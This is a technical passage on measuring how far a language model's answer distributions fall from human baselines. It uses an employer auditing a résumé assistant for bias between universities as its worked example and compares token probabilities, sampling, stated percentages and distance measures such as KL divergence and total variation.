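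Reading the probabilities of the answer tokens and rescaling them to sum to 1 takes one run of the model and involves no sampling error, but the result can mislead. Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.02, "B" has 0.01, and nearly all the rest belongs to "I", the start of "I can't answer that". The rescaled estimate is 67 percent A and 33 percent B, although hardly any user would see either answer.

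*My Answer is C* (2024) reports that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresent the written answers of models trained to follow instructions. It questions their use, especially on sensitive topics, where models are likely to refuse. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found, however, that on World Values Survey questions with fixed options, token probabilities closely tracked the share of each answer across repeated runs, with far less computation. Accuracy seems to depend on the model and the prompt, so an auditor should first compare both methods on some of the questions.

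The model's answer probabilities are often unavailable. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, note that OpenAI's API returns only the 20 most likely tokens, which may not include every answer option. Answers longer than one token need extra runs of the model. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimates that a distribution over 300 airport codes takes 300 to 900 runs.

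Models that reason in writing before they answer pose another problem. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reasoning may already have determined the answer, so the probabilities that follow it describe only the last step. A model that reaches A in half of its runs and B in the other half could show a probability near 100 percent for whichever answer it reached in each run.

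The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant also appears to concentrate probability on fewer answers. Gu and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, for a random digit with its reasoning switched off. Two digits received 97 percent of the probability, whereas no digit received more than 14 percent in the version of the model without that training.

### Separate runs and long lists

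Repeated sampling needs no access to probabilities. The auditor runs the prompt $n$ times and counts the answers. If the true share of an answer is $p$ and the runs are independent, the standard error of the estimated share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 comments per university, the employer's estimate of 30 percent positive comments for B has a 95 percent margin of error of about 9 points either way. The 40-point gap between A and B has a margin of about 13 points. With 1,000 comments per university, the margin on the gap falls to 4 points. These margins assume the comments are independent. But a thousand comments on the same ten résumés would mostly show how the assistant treats those ten people.

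Hou and Wang (2026) stress in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* that running the model more times doesn't bring its behaviour any closer to people's answers.

That behaviour can be far from what the prompt requests. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked six models to describe a person in a coat, in 1,000 separate requests, and specified that 49.5 percent of the people should be men. GPT-4o made 75 percent of them men, and Llama 4 Scout made 2.8 percent men. Newer models have a similar problem. Gu and colleagues asked Google's Gemini models to inspect one of four computer servers, choosing each with equal probability. Over 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each inspected the server they chose least often about 0.1 percent of the time. Each call starts afresh, so the model has no record of its earlier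 choices and can't compensate for them.

A list of answers in one reply does provide such a record. Zhao and colleagues asked eleven models for 1,000 random numbers from each of 15 standard distributions, either in one reply or in separate calls. When the numbers came in one reply, the median model passed a statistical test on 7 percent of the distributions. When they came from separate calls, ten of the eleven models did not pass on any distribution.

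A list of values generated in one reply can make a model look more balanced than it is when it handles requests one at a time. Some lists that Gu and colleagues obtained from Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated themselves every ten values, so each value's share was about right, but the order was plainly not random. Across many lists, the first value was skewed. Lists are the right test for an application that requests them, such as one that asks for fifty practice cases in one reply.

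### Stated percentages

The remaining method is to ask the model to state the distribution, for example as "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%". Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, show how much the choice of method matters. They first told the model a biased coin's probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip, so the token probability of "H" should have equalled the number in the prompt. It was often far off, while the share of heads in a sequence of 30 flips and the percentage the model stated were both much closer.

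The next experiments tested opinions, using OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new dataset in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read books from a list of 235. Five models had to reproduce the answers of groups such as Democrats, women or the residents of a country. The prompt either just named the group or also gave its real answers to five other questions. The table shows the average total variation distance between the models' answers and the real ones, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap.

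| | Stated percentages | 30 answers in one reply | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option an equal share scores 0.363. GPT-4's token probabilities were further than that from people's answers because they put most of the weight on one or two options. Raising the temperature flattened them and brought GPT-4 to 0.273, but Meister and colleagues chose the temperature using the real answers, which a forecaster wouldn't have. The lists are at a disadvantage because they are short. Even 30 draws from the true distribution would have scored 0.115 by chance alone.

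These models are old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones, but later work has largely confirmed the advantage of stated percentages. Ahnert and colleagues generated 32 million survey answers with ten open models and eight methods, and stated percentages consistently matched the distributions of population groups best. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) found an average match of 81 out of 100 for stated percentages and 64 for repeated sampling. Some of that difference must come from drawing only five samples per question, which limited sampled shares to multiples of 20 percent. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that models trained on records of human behaviour are an exception and tend to do better when sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when it stated percentages.

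A good score on this task means that the model is good at guessing how other people would answer. On two of the three datasets, Meister and colleagues also asked people to guess how each group would answer. People's guesses had an average distance of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages. This did little to reassure the researchers, because nobody would replace a survey with people's guesses about each other.

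### When the top answers differ

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, call the percentages a model states its "knowledge distribution" and its token probabilities its "behaviour distribution". They had three open models answer World Values Survey questions as people from particular countries would. For 37 percent of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest token probability. A model can therefore score well on its stated percentages for an answer that it would not give.

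The stated percentages were hardly better than the token probabilities at identifying a country's most popular answer. On a score from 0 to 1 with partial credit for near misses, the two methods differed by at most 0.022 for any model. But the stated percentages came closer to the spread of people's answers. On a scale from 0 (everything on one option) to 1 (equal shares), people's answers averaged 0.77. With no country named in the prompt, the stated percentages averaged 0.83 to 0.87, depending on the model, and the token probabilities averaged 0.17 to 0.51.

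A flat distribution can also score high by accident. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their opinions matched the percentages OLMo-3.1-32B produced, again with no country named. Mongolia came second, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Both Mongolians' answers and the model's percentages were spread almost evenly over the options. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the model scored 0.888 for Mongolia, but equal shares for every option would have scored 0.863. For the United States the figures are 0.892 and 0.800, so that match is harder to explain by flatness alone.

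Their remedy is a weighted average of the token probabilities $D_{lp}$ and the stated percentages $D_{vb}$:

$$D = w\,D_{lp} + (1-w)\,D_{vb}, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1$$

The method blends the token probabilities with the stated percentages, giving the token probabilities a weight $w$ that is fitted once for each model and dataset. The fit keeps the blend close to the stated percentages and adds a penalty whenever the blend's top answer differs from the top answer by token probability. Suppose the token probabilities for three options are 0.90, 0.10 and 0, and the stated percentages are 30, 45 and 25. With $w = 0.2$, the blend is 42, 38 and 20 percent. The first option is now on top, as it is by token probability, and the spread is still close to the stated one.

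On average over six models and the three datasets that Meister and colleagues used, the blend raised agreement on the top answer from 71.6 to 95.6 percent, but the total variation distance from people's answers also rose, from 28.8 to 33.8 percent. Mongolia fell from second place to tenth for OLMo-3.1-32B, while the United States stayed in the top two for all six models. Liu and colleagues also compared the country scores with the models' accuracy in a quiz on everyday culture, for the 11 countries with both. The blended scores tracked accuracy better than the stated ones in 10 of 12 comparisons, so the blend probably removes some accidental matches.

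The gain in agreement is less impressive than it looks because the fit penalises disagreement directly and the distance from people's answers grew by about a sixth. Liu and colleagues also treat a model's single most likely answer as its behaviour, which is correct only at temperature zero. An audit at any other temperature needs the frequencies of all the answers, which the blend doesn't supply because it is a compromise between behaviour and a forecast. Further training can instead bring a model's sampled answers closer to the percentages it states.

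### The order of the options

Multiple-choice answers also depend on how the options are laid out. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave models 1,000 exam questions in which each letter was correct equally often. Llama-30B chose A 34.6 percent of the time and D 15.8 percent. In a fuller test, moving every correct answer to A raised the model's accuracy from 53.1 to 68.2 percent, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2 percent.

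Much of this bias came from the letters. When Zheng, Zhou and colleagues removed them and had GPT-3.5 write out its chosen option, most of the imbalance disappeared. Telling the model that the options were in random order didn't help. In some other models, an option's position in the list still affected how often it was chosen after the letters were removed.

Written answers are less sensitive to layout than token probabilities. Ahnert and colleagues presented the same options as words or as letters, in the original or the reverse order, and measured how well the answers agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For models with 32 to 70 billion weights, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.76 when the model answered freely and then sorted its own answer into one of the options. *Look at the Text* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about layout.

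To cancel the remaining effect, the auditor can rotate the $n$ options so that each appears once in every position, and average the results:

$$\bar P(v) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} P_k(v)$$

Here $P_k(v)$ is the probability of option $v$, whichever letter it has, in the $k$-th rotation. Running every rotation takes $n$ times as many queries. A method from Zheng, Zhou and colleagues needs fewer because it reorders the options for only about 5 percent of the questions. It uses these to estimate how much probability the model gives each letter regardless of the option beside it, then divides the letter probabilities on the other questions by those estimates. If the model gives A 0.6 and B 0.4 whatever they stand for, an observed split of 0.6 to 0.4 becomes even.

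Removing the effect of order is sometimes a mistake. Hou and Wang observe that if everyone in a survey saw the options in the same order, an average over other orders estimates something the survey didn't measure. Similarly, if a deployed assistant fills in a screening form that always lists "reject" before "interview", that order affects real candidates, and the audit should include its effect.

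### From free text to a score

The employer's assistant writes sentences rather than option letters, so the employer has to rely on the classifier's counts. Refusals should be a separate category in those counts so that they aren't left out of the shares unnoticed.

The classifier makes mistakes, and these carry over into the estimate. Call its sensitivity $q_1$, the share of truly positive comments that it labels positive, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of other comments that it correctly labels as not positive. If the true share of positive comments is $\theta$, the classifier will on average report

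$$r = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes estimating $q_1$ and $q_0$ from a sample that people have labelled too, and then correcting the reported share. Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{r + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

The employer's classifier labeled 70 percent of comments positive for university A and 30 percent for B. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the true shares are 75 and 25 percent, so the true gap is 50 points instead of the measured 40. Classifier error rates that are the same for both universities make the gap look smaller.

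Now suppose the classifier misses more of the praise for B's graduates, so its sensitivity for them is only 0.6. B's true share is then 40 percent and the gap is 35 points. If the employer had applied A's error rates to both universities, the correction would have moved the gap in the wrong direction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing one correction in this way without justification. It also notes that when two shares are nearly equal, even a modest leftover error can make the lower one appear higher.

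The error rates could plausibly differ between universities, because a name alone can shift a classifier's score, as country names did in the SAGED tests. The employer can replace the university's name with a neutral placeholder before scoring and before people label the sample. That won't help if the assistant praises B's graduates in different words, which the classifier may recognise less often, so the employer still needs labelled comments for each university. The labelled sample also has to be large enough. If the estimate of 0.6 is based on 100 truly positive comments, its margin of error is about plus or minus 10 points, and that uncertainty alone means B's true share could be anywhere from 33 to 50 percent.

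### Auditing an assistant or predicting a survey

To audit the assistant, the employer should sample its outputs on many different résumés, using the same model version, prompt, temperature and layout that candidates encounter. Asking the assistant what share of its comments on B's graduates is positive would produce a forecast, which may not match the comments it writes. When the assistant outputs only "yes" or "no", token probabilities are a reasonable shortcut, provided they agree with its written answers in a trial.

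For predicting a survey, stated percentages from a strong model are usually the best choice. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested this on current models and expressed accuracy as a number of people. A model is worth $r$ respondents if its average squared error equals that of a survey of $r$ randomly chosen people:

$$r = \frac{V}{G}$$

$V$ is the average squared error from asking one random person, and $G$ is the model's average squared error. On 961 questions from older surveys, Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a survey of 23 people and GPT-6 Astra as accurate as a survey of 21, while assigning every option an equal share was as accurate as a survey of 4. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training, the best model was as accurate as a survey of 49 people, which has a typical error of about 7 percentage points on a question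 that splits people 60 to 40.

Simulating a panel of sixteen people was not consistently better than asking for the percentages directly. The three smallest models had trouble writing sensible percentages, so Bang and colleagues instead used those models' token probabilities, rescaled using other questions.

Accuracy varies widely between questions. The worst-predicted tenth accounted for half of the best model's squared error, and even that model was only as accurate as a sample of 13 to 17 respondents on the survey collections covering Africa, Latin America and a wide mix of countries. A forecast for one important question, or for people who write little of what is online, can therefore be much less accurate than the average.

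## Measuring the gap: KL divergence, calibration error and their limits

The employer now has two lists of shares, one from the baseline and one estimated from the assistant, and needs a number for how far apart they are. Researchers use several measures, but each discards some of the information in the lists, so a model can score well on one while making an error that another would reveal.

### Four distances between distributions

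Let $P$ be the model's distribution and $Q$ the baseline. For example, $P$ could be the distribution of comments on university A's graduates, and $Q$ the distribution of comments on university B's graduates. The shares of negative, neutral and positive comments are 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70 for A, and 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30 for B.

KL divergence, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares, using the first distribution as the weights:

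$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

For the two universities, the terms are −0.07, −0.17 and 0.59, which add up to 0.35 nats with the natural logarithm, or about 0.51 bits with base 2. Since $e^{0.35}$ is about 1.4, a comment drawn from A's distribution is typically 1.4 times as likely under A's distribution as under B's. With B first, the result is 0.37 nats. KL divergence has no upper limit.

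Total variation distance is easier to explain to a hiring manager:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_v |P(v) - Q(v)|$$

The total variation distance here is half the sum of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.40, which is 0.40. This means 40 of every 100 comments on B's graduates would have to change category to match A's distribution.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

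$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \frac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same whichever distribution comes first, and it can't exceed 1 bit. For the universities it is 0.125 bits, or 0.086 nats. Some researchers report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.35 with base-2 logarithms and 0.29 with natural logarithms. One comparison can therefore appear as four numbers under nearly the same name. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* uses the divergence in some tables and the distance in others, so readers need to check the definition before comparing results.

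None of these measures takes account of the order of the categories. Changing a comment from negative to neutral counts as much as changing it from negative to positive. Wasserstein distance multiplies the share that has to move by how far it moves. For categories one step apart, it is

$$W(P, Q) = \sum_v |F_P(v) - F_Q(v)|$$

where $F(v)$ is the share of answers at or below $v$. Turning B's distribution into A's means moving 15 percent of comments from negative to neutral and 40 percent from neutral to positive, which makes 0.55 steps. Dividing by the length of the scale, two steps, gives 0.275. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, use this scaled form for survey questions with ordered answers and total variation for the rest. Wasserstein distance treats both steps as equally important, which would be wrong for an employer who rejects everyone with a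 negative comment.

### A view that disappears

Suppose 90 percent of people support a policy and 10 percent oppose it, but a model always supports it. With the model as the first argument, the KL divergence is $\ln(1/0.9)$, or 0.105 nats. Opposition adds nothing to the sum because each term is weighted by the model's share, which is zero for opposition. With the baseline as the first argument, the sum contains $0.1 \ln(0.1/0)$, so the divergence is infinite.

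The result reverses when the model makes the opposite mistake. If everyone supports the policy and the model opposes it in 10 percent of its answers, the divergence is infinite with the model's distribution as the first argument and 0.105 nats with the baseline first.

Guan and colleagues put the model first in the divergence. That order suits an auditor who mainly worries about answers that no real person would give. But language models often put too much probability on a few answers, and then the divergence can be low even though the model leaves out a minority view. The order also matters if someone steers a model by minimising the divergence. Dropping a small group's view adds little to the divergence when the model comes first. Putting the baseline first forces the model to keep some probability on every option that people choose, even if it also produces a few implausible answers as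 a result.

*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) compares simulated answers with an American election survey. It uses Jensen-Shannon divergence instead of KL divergence, partly because Jensen-Shannon divergence is always finite. But it can be too small to attract attention. The model that never opposes the policy has a Jensen-Shannon divergence of only 0.052 bits and a total variation distance of 0.10. A model that raised opposition from 10 to 20 percent would have the same total variation distance, because the measure has no sign. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias* therefore adds a signed score for how far the model leans towards socially desirable answers. The employer can get similar information by subtracting one share of positive comments from the other.

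### Comparing answers question by question

Suppose the baseline gives one candidate a sentiment score of 0.9 and another 0.1, while the assistant gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both distributions contain the same two scores, so the KL divergence and the other three distances are all zero, even though the assistant has praised the weak candidate and criticised the strong one.

Guan and colleagues use a second measure that detects this, which they call calibration error. For $d$ questions, with $f_j$ as the score of the answer to question $j$, it is

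$$\mathrm{CE} = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \left| f_j^{\text{model}} - f_j^{\text{baseline}} \right|$$

Both gaps in the example are 0.8, so the calibration error is 0.8. In the paper's experiments, KL divergence fell sharply, but calibration error fell much less.

The calibration error is at least the Wasserstein distance between the pooled scores, because that distance is the smallest average gap that any pairing of the scores could produce. If each comment on an A graduate were paired with one on a B graduate, the average gap would be between 0.55 and 1.25 steps, depending on the pairing, and 0.81 if the paired scores were unrelated. The shares alone aren't enough to determine which pairing applies.

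Calibration error can also make a good model look bad, especially when each score comes from a single reply. Suppose the recruiters and the assistant both drew their comments on every résumé from exactly B's distribution. Two comments on the same résumé would still differ by 0.74 steps on average. The employer can reduce this difference by averaging several comments per résumé, and can check for instability by rerunning the unchanged assistant, as in a name-swap test. But averaging also hides how much the scores vary. If half the recruiters' comments score 0 and half score 1, an assistant whose comments always score 0.5 has no calibration error.

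The name invites confusion, because in machine learning "calibration" usually means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Among answers to which the model gives a probability of 0.8, 80 percent should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $N$ answers into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and averages the difference:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

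Calibration error needs a correct answer for each question, which opinions don't have. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) show in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that if the majority's answer is used instead, a classifier that matches human judgments exactly can score worse than one that doesn't. In their data, 100 people had judged how each pair of sentences was logically related, and often disagreed. An imaginary classifier that copied their votes exactly had an expected calibration error of 0.25, while a real one had 0.14. If 60 of the 100 people choose an answer, the imaginary classifier gives that answer a probability of 0.6, but its accuracy is 1 because the majority answer always counts as correct.

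Baan and colleagues therefore measured the total variation distance between each classifier's predictions and people's votes on each question. The perfect copy scored 0 and the real classifier scored 0.26. Rescaling the real classifier's confidence reduced its expected calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but its distance from the votes fell only to 0.22. A low calibration error, as usually measured, is poor evidence that a model reproduces a human baseline.

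### A perfect match doesn't score zero

Shares counted from a limited number of answers vary by chance, and since a distance can't be negative, chance can't cancel out. If $n$ answers come from a baseline with $k$ possible values, their expected KL divergence from that baseline is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat P \,\|\, Q)\right] \approx \frac{k-1}{2n}$$

The formula follows from a classical theorem, which *Finite-sample concentration of the empirical relative entropy around its mean* (2022) restates. If each of the $k$ values has a nonzero probability, $2n$ times the divergence approaches a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom as $n$ grows. The mean of that distribution is $k-1$.

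With ten bins and 40 answers, a model that matches the baseline perfectly would still score about 0.11 nats on average because of sampling error, and would exceed 0.21 about 5% of the time. With the employer's three categories and 100 comments, the average is only 0.01. If the baseline is also a sample of $m$ answers, its sampling error adds about $(k-1)/(2m)$. This extra error matters most for small groups. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) gives examples in which a sample of a small subgroup clearly differs from the distribution in the full survey.

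Subtracting the expected noise can give a poor correction. *Monte Carlo convergence of rival samplers* (2013) considers a correction of this form too crude because it depends only on how many bins are occupied, not on how evenly the answers fill them. It can also overshoot badly when there are few samples per bin. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), the correction lowered the average estimate from 2.59 bits to −1.15 bits, although the quantity can't be negative.

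It is safer to simulate the distance a perfect match would produce. The auditor draws $n$ answers from the baseline, measures their distance from it, and repeats this a thousand times. Zheng and colleagues used such a check to rule out chance as the explanation for their AP-Bench results. With a human baseline, the auditor can also split the people into two groups and compare them with each other. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), the labels from a group of models had a total variation distance of 0.49 from people's labels. This was close to the 0.45 between two halves of the human annotators and well below the 0.75 for randomised labels.

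Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compares the gap between a model and a population with the gaps between countries. On World Values Survey questions, the KL divergence was 0.07 between the United States and the United Kingdom, and 0.44 between Germany and Iran. With its best settings, an early Mistral model had a divergence of 0.26 from the American answers. The KL estimates took several hundred runs to settle, compared with about 100 for the squared difference between average answers. Most of the earlier studies Libovický reviewed used far fewer, typically between one and ten.

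A significance test shows only whether chance alone could explain the gap. With enough answers, even a trivial gap is statistically significant, so the test can't replace a measure of the gap's size.

### Bins, empty bins and missing answers

Sentiment scores can take any value between 0 and 1, and auditors usually group them into bins before calculating KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence or total variation. The results can depend on where the bin boundaries fall. Suppose a model's outputs always score 0.49 and the baseline is always 0.51. If one bin runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the binned distributions are identical. If a boundary falls at 0.5, they don't overlap, so total variation is 1 and KL divergence is infinite. The Wasserstein distance between the raw scores is 0.02 in either case.

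Merging bins never increases KL divergence, but how much it reduces the divergence depends on which bins are merged. If the employer combines neutral and positive comments, the divergence of A from B falls from 0.35 to 0.09 nats, while combining negative and neutral comments lowers it only to 0.34. An auditor who tried several groupings could choose one that makes the gap look small, so the bins should be fixed before the results are known. Coarse bins are reasonable for a small sample because they reduce sampling noise.

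An empty bin in the second distribution makes KL divergence infinite even if the missing answer is merely rare. A common repair, which *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) analyses, adds a constant $c$ to each count $N_v$ in the second sample:

$$\hat Q(v) = \frac{N_v + c}{n + kc}$$

The result can depend heavily on $c$. Suppose the auditor has 100 answers from the model that never produces the view held by 10 percent of people. With the baseline first, the same answers give a divergence of 0.15 nats for $c = 1$ and 0.60 for $c = 0.01$. A list of the options missing from the model's answers, with the share of people who chose each, is more informative.

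Some outputs fit no bin, such as refusals or stories that don't mention a character's religion. Zheng and colleagues calculate distances only from texts with a usable value and report the share of usable texts separately. That share was at least 77 percent in 95 percent of the combinations they examined, but only 3 percent in the worst. The share matters because a model that hardly ever mentions religion could get the same distance score as one that always does.

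### Good scores for uninformed guesses

As with OLMo-3.1-32B and Mongolia, a distribution can be close to people's answers by accident, even if it contains no information about the question. In *RADIUS*, Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate 1,000 people and compared their answers with a bell-shaped curve over the options, drawn without regard to the question's content. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the curve's average total variation distance from real answers was 0.25. The simulated people's answers were farther away, at 0.31 to 0.38 depending on the source of their profiles. But the simulated people's most common answer matched the public's on 67 to 77 percent of the questions, allowing for ties, compared with 45 percent for the curve.

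Two distributions can also be a small distance apart and still have different majority answers. On a question about limiting sugar, 57 percent of real people but only 34 percent of simulated people chose the first of two answers, yet the Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.03. On another question, the total variation distance was just 0.08, but the most common answers still differed.

Differences between groups can disappear in the same way. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 169,125 answers to 174 OpinionQA questions. Each prompt described one respondent by up to 12 attributes, such as age, party and religion, and the model had to answer as that person. They tested it on new respondents to the same questions and on 65 new questions, sampling eight answers per prompt.

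They compared three kinds of training. One fitted the model's token probabilities to the answer shares of demographic groups by minimising KL divergence, with the human baseline first. Another rewarded the model for giving the same answer as the real person. Their own method added a reward for matching group shares:

$$R = p_{q,g}(v) - \bar f_{q,g}(v)$$

Here $p_{q,g}(v)$ is the share of people in group $g$ who gave answer $v$ to question $q$, and $\bar f_{q,g}(v)$ is a running estimate of how often the model gives that answer when simulating the group. If 30 percent of Republicans chose an answer and the model has chosen it for 20 percent of simulated Republicans, choosing it again scores 0.10. Ordered answers use a version based on cumulative shares.

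As a check, Ma and colleagues included a predictor that ignored demographics and drew every person's answer from the overall shares for the question. They scored all methods on accuracy, on the average Jensen-Shannon divergence over questions and groups, and on how well the model's group differences matched real ones. For the last score, they subtracted the overall share of each answer from each group's share, for both the model and people, and correlated the two sets of differences. A score of 1 means the two sets rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

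| | Accuracy | Divergence (nats) | Group correlation | Accuracy, new questions | Divergence, new questions | Group correlation, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores demographics | 0.4641 | 0.0071 | −0.001 | 0.5132 | 0.0062 | 0.012 |
| No further training | 0.3985 | 0.1688 | 0.218 | 0.5145 | 0.1198 | 0.231 |
| KL training | 0.4716 | 0.0075 | 0.077 | 0.4588 | 0.0309 | 0.062 |
| Accuracy reward | 0.5156 | 0.1036 | 0.301 | 0.5350 | 0.1030 | 0.310 |
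| Accuracy and group rewards | 0.5239 | 0.0679 | 0.329 | 0.5308 | 0.0879 | 0.328 |

On the familiar questions, the predictor that ignored demographics had a lower divergence than every trained model, but its group differences were unrelated to the real ones. Its result on the new questions is less remarkable because it received the true overall shares, which a real forecaster wouldn't have.

The low score is possible because Jensen-Shannon divergence grows roughly with the square of a small gap. If the public splits 50 to 50 on a question and one group splits 60 to 40, the divergence is only about 0.005 nats. Most demographic groups are fairly close to the overall average on most questions, so a predictor that makes the same prediction for every group still gets a low divergence.

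Similarly, KL training reduced the divergence to 0.0075, but the model's group correlation was lower than before training. This model also used a different prompt and starting point from the two trained with rewards, so the KL objective may not be the only cause.

One question asked how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. Among real respondents, 52 percent of Democrats and 13 percent of Republicans answered "a great deal". The model trained only for accuracy reversed the difference, giving 46 percent for Democrats and 50 percent for Republicans, while the model trained with both rewards gave 51 and 25 percent. Ma and colleagues picked this question as an illustration, and the model figures come from only 33 Democrats and 31 Republicans.

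The group correlation measures the direction of differences but not their size, so a model that exaggerated every difference could score well. Even the best value in the table, 0.329, is low. With the added reward, the correlation on new questions fell for every age group even though the divergence improved. The experiment covers one small model and one survey, but the result for the predictor that ignored demographics doesn't depend on the model.

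The employer could make the same mistake. Suppose an assistant ignored the résumés and picked its comments at random, in the recruiters' overall proportions. It would match those proportions almost perfectly. If the recruiters viewed the two universities' graduates similarly, its divergence for each university would also be small, even though its comments would be useless for choosing between candidates.

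### How a person's answers fit together

A model that simulates survey respondents can match the real share of each answer on every question and still get the combinations of answers wrong. In a real population, people who support one policy often oppose another, and the simulated respondents may not show that pattern.

Williams and colleagues tested this on 193 World Values Survey questions and ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. They compared persona prompts with OpinionGPT, a model fine-tuned on posts from online forums for each group, and took 500 answers per question. On single questions, OpinionGPT came closer to people's answers for eight of the ten groups. They also calculated each group's average answer to every question with ordered answers, then measured how strongly each pair of questions moved together across the groups. The correlation between the models'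 pattern and people's was 0.158 for persona prompts and 0.090 for OpinionGPT, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the real respondents.

The ranking of the two methods therefore reversed, but both did so badly that the reversal matters little in practice. OpinionGPT was slightly closer in the size of the correlations. Both methods also used Phi-3, a small older model.

Because this measure uses group averages, it can't show whether individual respondents are realistic. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) proves that shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a group leaves the score unchanged. A generator that drew each answer independently from the group's human answer shares scored 0.994, almost the same as the 0.995 for two halves of the real data.

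They instead treat a person's answers to 100 questions as a single point and look for the nearest simulated person. Their respondent coverage gap is

$$\mathrm{RCG} = \frac{d^{95}_{H \to G}}{d^{95}_{H \to H}}$$

The score divides the 95th percentile of the distances from real people to their nearest simulated person by the 95th percentile of their distances to the nearest other real person. A second sample of real people scores about 1. On the World Values Survey, six language models scored 1.20 to 1.28, worse than the 1.16 for independent draws. A simple statistical model that also reproduced the correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.04.

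Kumagae and Kaneko fitted the statistical generators to the same people they used for the test, which gave those generators an advantage. Still, when they also used the human data to correct the language models' shares on each question, the models' scores only fell to between 1.13 and 1.15. Larger models and longer answer histories helped in some cases, but no setting beat the statistical model with correlations.

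A model's answers can also be too strongly correlated with each other. In Libovický's experiment, the Mistral model that came closest to American answers gave answers that were much more strongly correlated than real people's. Its pattern of correlations was further from the American pattern than that of any human population in the comparison.

### Which measures to report together

The employer should publish the shares, along with the number of comments and résumés behind them and a separate count of refusals. Total variation distance is a good main figure if the employer also reports the average distance that sampling alone would produce. For the two universities, with 100 comments each, the distance is 0.40, while two samples from a single distribution would differ by about 0.07 on average. The Wasserstein distance also reflects whether the comments moved one step or two. For comparison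 with published work, the employer can include Jensen-Shannon divergence, stating the base of the logarithm and whether the figure is a divergence or its square root.

A list of categories that occur in the baseline but never in the output is more useful than an infinite KL divergence. If a steering method minimises KL divergence, the report should state which distribution comes first and how bins and empty categories were handled.

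Those figures all describe pooled comments, so the employer also needs the calibration error across résumés, compared with the gap between two runs of the unchanged assistant. The employer should report the signed difference between A and B for both the assistant and the baseline, since an average distance can hide it. Someone simulating survey respondents also needs to check the most common answers and the combinations of answers, but these checks add little for one-line comments on candidates.

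At least one of these measures should not be used in the steering. A method that minimises KL divergence will usually lower it, but may not improve the results for individual résumés or reduce the difference between the universities.

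## Steering by mixing prompted perspectives

The employer has measured the gap between the comments on the two universities and now wants to narrow it. The easiest thing to change first is the prompt. The employer could ask the assistant to be fair, tell it to write as a certain kind of person, or divide the comments among several such personas in chosen proportions. Multi-Perspective Fusion, a 2025 method, takes the last approach and calculates the proportions from a baseline.

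### Asking the model to be fair

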